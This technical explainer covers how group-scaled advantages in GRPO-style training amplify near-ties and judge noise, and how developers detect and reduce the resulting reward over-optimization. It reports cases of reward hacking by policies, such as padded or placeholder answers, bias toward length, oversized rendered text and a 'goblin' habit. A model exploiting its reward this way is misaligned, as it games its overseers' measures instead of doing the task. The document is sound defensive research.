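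MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them, so every reward has equal influence. With this change, the translation model won 68.8% of comparisons. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) do the same in *GDPO*, a method from NVIDIA, and then rescale the sums over the whole batch. They object that GRPO gives total rewards of 0 and 1 the same advantages as 0 and 2, even when the output scoring 2 is better in two respects. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of outputs in the correct format from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs.

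### What separate scaling does to near-ties

The table shows the advantage of the last of four outputs when style has a weight of 0.1. Separate scaling applies the weight after dividing, and the table leaves out GDPO's batch step.

| Content scores | Style scores | Add, then group scaling | Scale separately, then add | Add, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.34 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
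| 7.00, 7.01, 7.02, 7.03 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1.34 | 1.21 | −0.14 |
| 7.00, 7.01, 7.02, 7.03 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.015 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5.03, 5.02, 5.01, 5.00 | 1.34 | 1.21 | 3.00 |

Scaling the content and style rewards separately makes the weight effective again. In the first row, where content ties exactly, style produces a tenth of a full-sized update. GDPO's batch step preserves this reduction as long as content varies in other groups. If every group in the batch ties on content, the weight cancels again.

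Near-ties on content still produce full-sized advantages, as the second and third rows show. Separate scaling also enlarges near-ties on the minor quality, which ordinary GRPO would have ignored. In the last row, style differences of 0.01 cancel a tenth of the advantage from a wide gap in content. With equal weights, as in MO-GRPO, they would cancel all of it. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when some qualities matter more or some reward models are less reliable.

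Wang tested scaling the prediction bonus separately, which limited its contribution to λ. The agents didn't collapse, but they succeeded only 27.9% and 32.1% of the time in two runs, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% without the bonus. The bonus kept the same influence however small the real differences in prediction became.

Dropping the division can leave a minor reward too weak. In the tool experiment, the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. Without the division, 0% of the model's outputs had the correct format. One likely reason is that the division had produced full-sized updates for format whenever correctness tied. These updates were useful because a program could check the format exactly.

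Dividing each reward by its own fixed constant, as already described for judges with different scales, avoids both problems. Ichihara and colleagues tried this with means and standard deviations measured on earlier translation data. It prevented exploitation of the readability score and performed only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than scaling within each group, but warn that the statistics differ between datasets.

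Another option is to give the minor reward only when the main reward is high enough. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 changed little, even with GDPO, so the cancellation of the coefficient can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the small effect to length being much easier to learn than correctness. When they rewarded only correct answers for being short, GDPO's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

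This condition removes the bonus from groups where every attempt fails, so the bonus can't cause the collapse that Wang saw in those groups, but it also can't help an agent that never succeeds. When all answers are correct, length still determines the whole update under GRPO. With a graded judge, the threshold can also turn a near-tie into a large difference in reward. If essays need a 7 for content to earn the length bonus, a short essay that scores 7.01 gets the full bonus and one that scores 6.99 gets none, although the judge might reverse their order on a second reading.

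## Checking whether near-ties are steering a training run

Before changing the algorithm, a developer can measure how much of each update comes from near-ties. They can first check the logs, then score the outputs a second time and bring in an independent judge, and finally read the outputs themselves.

### Where the squared advantage comes from

At each update, the developer logs the standard deviation of each group's rewards alongside the judge's noise, measured earlier by repeat scoring. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phone apps, plots each group's standard deviation against its average reward and draws a line at 0.01. With a noisy judge, the line should be near the noise level.

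Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the log covers 1,000 groups of equal size. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.22 in the 600 tight groups and 0.8 in the 400 wide ones.

| | Tight groups | Wide groups |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of scores | 0.0484 | 0.64 |
| Variance from noise | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Share of variance from quality | 17% | 94% |
| Share of squared advantage, group scaling | 60% | 40% |
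| Share of squared advantage, no division | 10% | 90% |

With group scaling, the tight groups contribute 60% of the squared advantage because they are 60% of the groups. Without group scaling, they contribute 600 × 0.0484 = 29 and the wide groups contribute 400 × 0.64 = 256, so the tight groups' share is 10%. Over all 1,000 groups, noise makes up 52% of the squared advantage with group scaling and 14% without it.

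These figures need to be averaged over many groups. With this judge, eight equally good outputs can easily have a measured standard deviation anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30, so one group's spread is weak evidence of how much its outputs differ in quality.

### Judging a sample again

Next, the developer scores a sample of whole groups a second time, recomputes the advantages and counts how many have changed sign. If quality and errors both follow bell curves, the expected share is

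P(sign changes) = arccos(ρ) / π,

where ρ is the share of variance that comes from quality. Pure noise gives 50%. In the example, 44% of advantages in the tight groups should change sign, and 11% in the wide ones. The share of wrong signs in the original scores is somewhat lower, at 36% and 8%, because the second reading is as noisy as the first.

Many of the changes will involve advantages close to zero, which hardly affect training. A second statistic gives large advantages more weight and estimates ρ directly. It is the product of each output's two deviations from its group's mean, averaged over outputs and divided by the average squared deviation.

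An ordinary reward model gives the same output the same score every time, so the second scoring has to use either reworded outputs, like those of Zheng and colleagues, or a copy of the model trained from another random seed.

### A judge that training never uses

Re-judging cannot detect errors that the judge repeats. To find those, the developer needs a more trustworthy judge that is not used in the updates and scores the policy's outputs at regular intervals. Comparing the two judges' scores can reveal over-optimization, in which the training judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to experiments in which the gap between a reward model's score and the true reward grew predictably as optimization went on. Policies trained with DPO show a similar decline when they move far from their reference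 model.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded answers to a separate set of questions. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, GPT-4o-mini's score had risen to 72%, while Claude's had fallen to about 28%. On science questions, Claude's score dropped 21.5 points from its peak.

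Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve but could not make the curves diverge. That is true of a bias that adds the same amount to every answer, but a bias toward length can make the curves diverge because the policy can write longer and longer answers. Yang and colleagues do concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes.

A panel of judges reduces this risk. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check each criterion that the training judge had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these credits that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. But even with the stronger training judge, judges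 who did not see the rubric preferred the model from before training. An independent judge should therefore also rate the answers as a whole.

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs fewer resources. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. In all four main runs, this drop reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel score's peak.

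Performance can decline early in a training run. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still only 0.007, so a developer monitoring only KL divergence would not have noticed the drop.

Training against a learned judge does not always end this way. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's probabilities with an answer key on 25,600 of the policy's own outputs. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps.

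Two judges can also share a weakness. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an exploit raises every judge's score by the same amount, no test based on the judges' disagreement can reliably detect it. In the paper's medical experiment, disagreement between two judges determined how strongly each output affected training. The score from a third judge, used only for evaluation, rose from 0.271 to 0.317.

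### Reading for drift in style

The last step is to read outputs from several points in the run side by side. Yang and colleagues found that late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and that every late science answer reached the length limit. The legal model cited more sources, used more legal jargon and wrote 86 more words per answer. Images can drift too, and Pref-GRPO's baselines produced oversaturated pictures. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generator that learned to render requested text with 95% accuracy by making the text huge. When people chose the best-looking image from several models, they picked this model's 8% of the time and the untrained model's 33%.

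If a habit stands out, the developer can test whether the reward favors it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a test, part of an investigation into why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Investigators compared outputs for the same task with and without those words, and found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favored the outputs with them in 76.2% of datasets. The habit had developed without a failed evaluation, and it also spread to responses that did not use that personality. One goblin in a metaphor makes little difference to an answer's quality, so such a mention can decide a near-tie, though OpenAI does not say whether near-ties or group scaling played a part. Running the same comparison only within tight groups would show which features the reward favors when quality is nearly equal.

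Some of the reading can be automated. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues calculated how probable each piece of the model's reasoning would be under every prompt in the batch. Reasoning that responds to its prompt should be most probable under that prompt, while stock reasoning would be so only by chance, or 1.6% of the time with 64 prompts. A related measure had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, whereas the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

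### How near-ties can feed over-optimization

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a score as quality plus bias plus random error, as the earlier discussion of judge noise does. Random errors only waste updates, but a policy can learn to exploit a bias or the fixed errors of an ordinary reward model.

Near-ties increase the relative weight of both bias and noise. Suppose that a policy's outputs differ widely in quality early in training but are nearly all good later, while the bias and the noise stay the same:

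| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of quality | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of bias | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of variance from quality | 83% | 5% |
| Share from bias | 3% | 19% |
| Share from noise | 13% | 76% |

With group scaling, the divisor falls from 0.55 to 0.23, so the same bias has 2.4 times as much effect on the policy late in training. Without the division, the bias's effect stays constant but still outweighs that of quality by the end. Removing the division can therefore slow over-optimization without preventing it.

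The effect of the divisor follows from arithmetic, and there is direct evidence that spreads shrink. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) found that rewards within groups varied less over the course of training on school math problems, as the policy concentrated on fewer answers. In the study of phone agents, the share of groups with little or no spread tended to rise. Both cases involve tasks that the policy mostly gets right or wrong, so it is an inference that a graded judge's scores for essays would shrink to the noise level in the same way.

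The claim that near-ties caused the declines in the rubric studies is also an inference. Yang and colleagues' medical policy earned 98% of the available reward on its training questions late in the run. With an average that high, the typical standard deviation within a group can't have exceeded 14 points, and group scaling would have enlarged whatever differences remained. But both teams attribute the decline to criteria that the training judge wrongly credited, and their comparisons change the rubric or the judge, not the divisor in group scaling.

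### SignCert-PO: less trust in fragile signs

The closest test of the idea comes from SignCert-PO, a method published in April 2026 in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It assumes that over-optimization often begins when an advantage has the wrong sign. A reward model typically ends with a layer that multiplies a list of features, h, by a list of weights and adds up the results. The smallest change in those weights that would reverse an output's advantage A has size

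R = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h̄ is the group's average feature list. R is small for near-ties and for outputs with unusual features. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by

1 − c/R,

and chooses c for each batch so that a fixed share of outputs, such as 40%, has an R below c.

Suppose two outputs have features at a distance of 10 from the group's average, and c is 0.02. An advantage of 0.5 gives R = 0.05 and a multiplier of 0.6, so the advantage shrinks to 0.3. An advantage of 0.1 gives R = 0.01 and a multiplier of −1, so it becomes −0.1, which means that SignCert-PO reverses the updates it treats as least reliable.

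In the experiments, a stronger "gold" judge stood in for true preferences. It labeled the data for a smaller reward model and later compared the trained policies' outputs with reference answers. The baseline was Dr. GRPO. The table shows win rates against the reference answers:

| Task and policy | Before this training | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
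| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On the first row, Gemma-3-27B, a judge from an unrelated model family, also preferred SignCert-PO, at 43.7% compared with 13.3%. Most of that row's gap comes from Dr. GRPO's late decline from a peak of 55.8% to 21.0%, so a developer with a trusted judge could have recovered much of the difference by stopping early. During the Dr. GRPO run, a growing share of advantages had a different sign from the one the gold judge would have given. This share stayed much lower with SignCert-PO.

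Most of the benefit seems to come from near-ties. A simpler version that ignored the features and weighted outputs only by the size of their advantages reached 54.3%, achieving 85% of the full method's gain over Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, so its near-ties already had small advantages, yet reducing their influence further still helped. However, the simpler version also reversed the smallest advantages, so it is unclear whether shrinking them to zero would have worked as well.

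SignCert-PO needs careful tuning. On the first row, the win rate was 20% when the share of reversed outputs was 0.1 and 60% when it was 0.4. The researchers chose the share using the gold judge. When they trained the reward model on 20 times as much preference data, it overfitted, and every setting of SignCert-PO did worse than Dr. GRPO. The method targets only wrong signs, not errors in the size of a reward.

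### Other causes of the same symptoms

A rising training score, a falling independent score and a drift in style can all occur without near-ties. To find the cause, a developer can start several runs from the same checkpoint and change one thing in each:

| Suspected cause | The one change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie amplification | One fixed divisor for all groups | The decline weakens or stops |
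| Biased judge | A judge with different habits, same divisor | The drift stops or takes another direction |
| Extreme scores | A cap on each score's distance from the group's median | The decline stops, though tight groups keep their full weight |
| Learning rate too high | A lower rate | KL spikes disappear, and quality is better at the same KL divergence |
| KL penalty too weak | A larger β | Quality holds up, while a fixed divisor alone makes no difference |

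The fixed divisor should keep the overall size of the updates the same, so that their balance with the KL penalty doesn't change. In the example with 1,000 groups, a divisor of 0.53 leaves the total squared advantage unchanged while cutting the tight groups' share from 60% to 10%.

If the fixed divisor helps, the tight groups might have been adding either noise or bias to the training signal. Averaging four scores per output distinguishes the two, provided the judge's errors vary from one reading to the next. Averaging halves the standard deviation of the noise, which raises quality's share of the variance in the tight groups from 17% to 46%, but it leaves any bias unchanged. If the drift continues at the same pace, that suggests bias.

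Extreme scores distort the advantages in groups with a wide spread, which the log of spreads would not flag. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers to a request for a "brief and practical tip". The reward model gave 20.0 to a padded answer full of buzzwords and 8.0 to a good, concise one. The padded answer pulled the mean up to 9.0, so its advantage was +1.66 and the good answer's was −0.15.

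A learning rate that is too high often looks different, because the training score itself becomes erratic or falls. In *S2T-RLHF* (2026), at a rate of 0.00001, methods that assign credit to very small pieces of text kept drifting while their reward got worse, and one developed large KL spikes after about 450 steps. Methods that assigned credit mainly to whole sentences stayed steadier at the same rate, so the learning rate was not the only cause. A lower rate slows every kind of drift, so the runs should be compared at equal KL divergence rather than at equal steps.

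The effect of raising β is also hard to interpret, because a larger β restrains the policy regardless of what is moving it. The causes can overlap. In the SignCert-PO experiments, both methods collapsed when β was 0.001, and SignCert-PO did better at 0.005 and 0.01. A developer with enough compute should test the fixed divisor at more than one β and with several random seeds. Dr. GRPO's final win rate on the smallest model had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across three seeds, so one pair of runs could easily hide a moderate effect or produce a spurious one.
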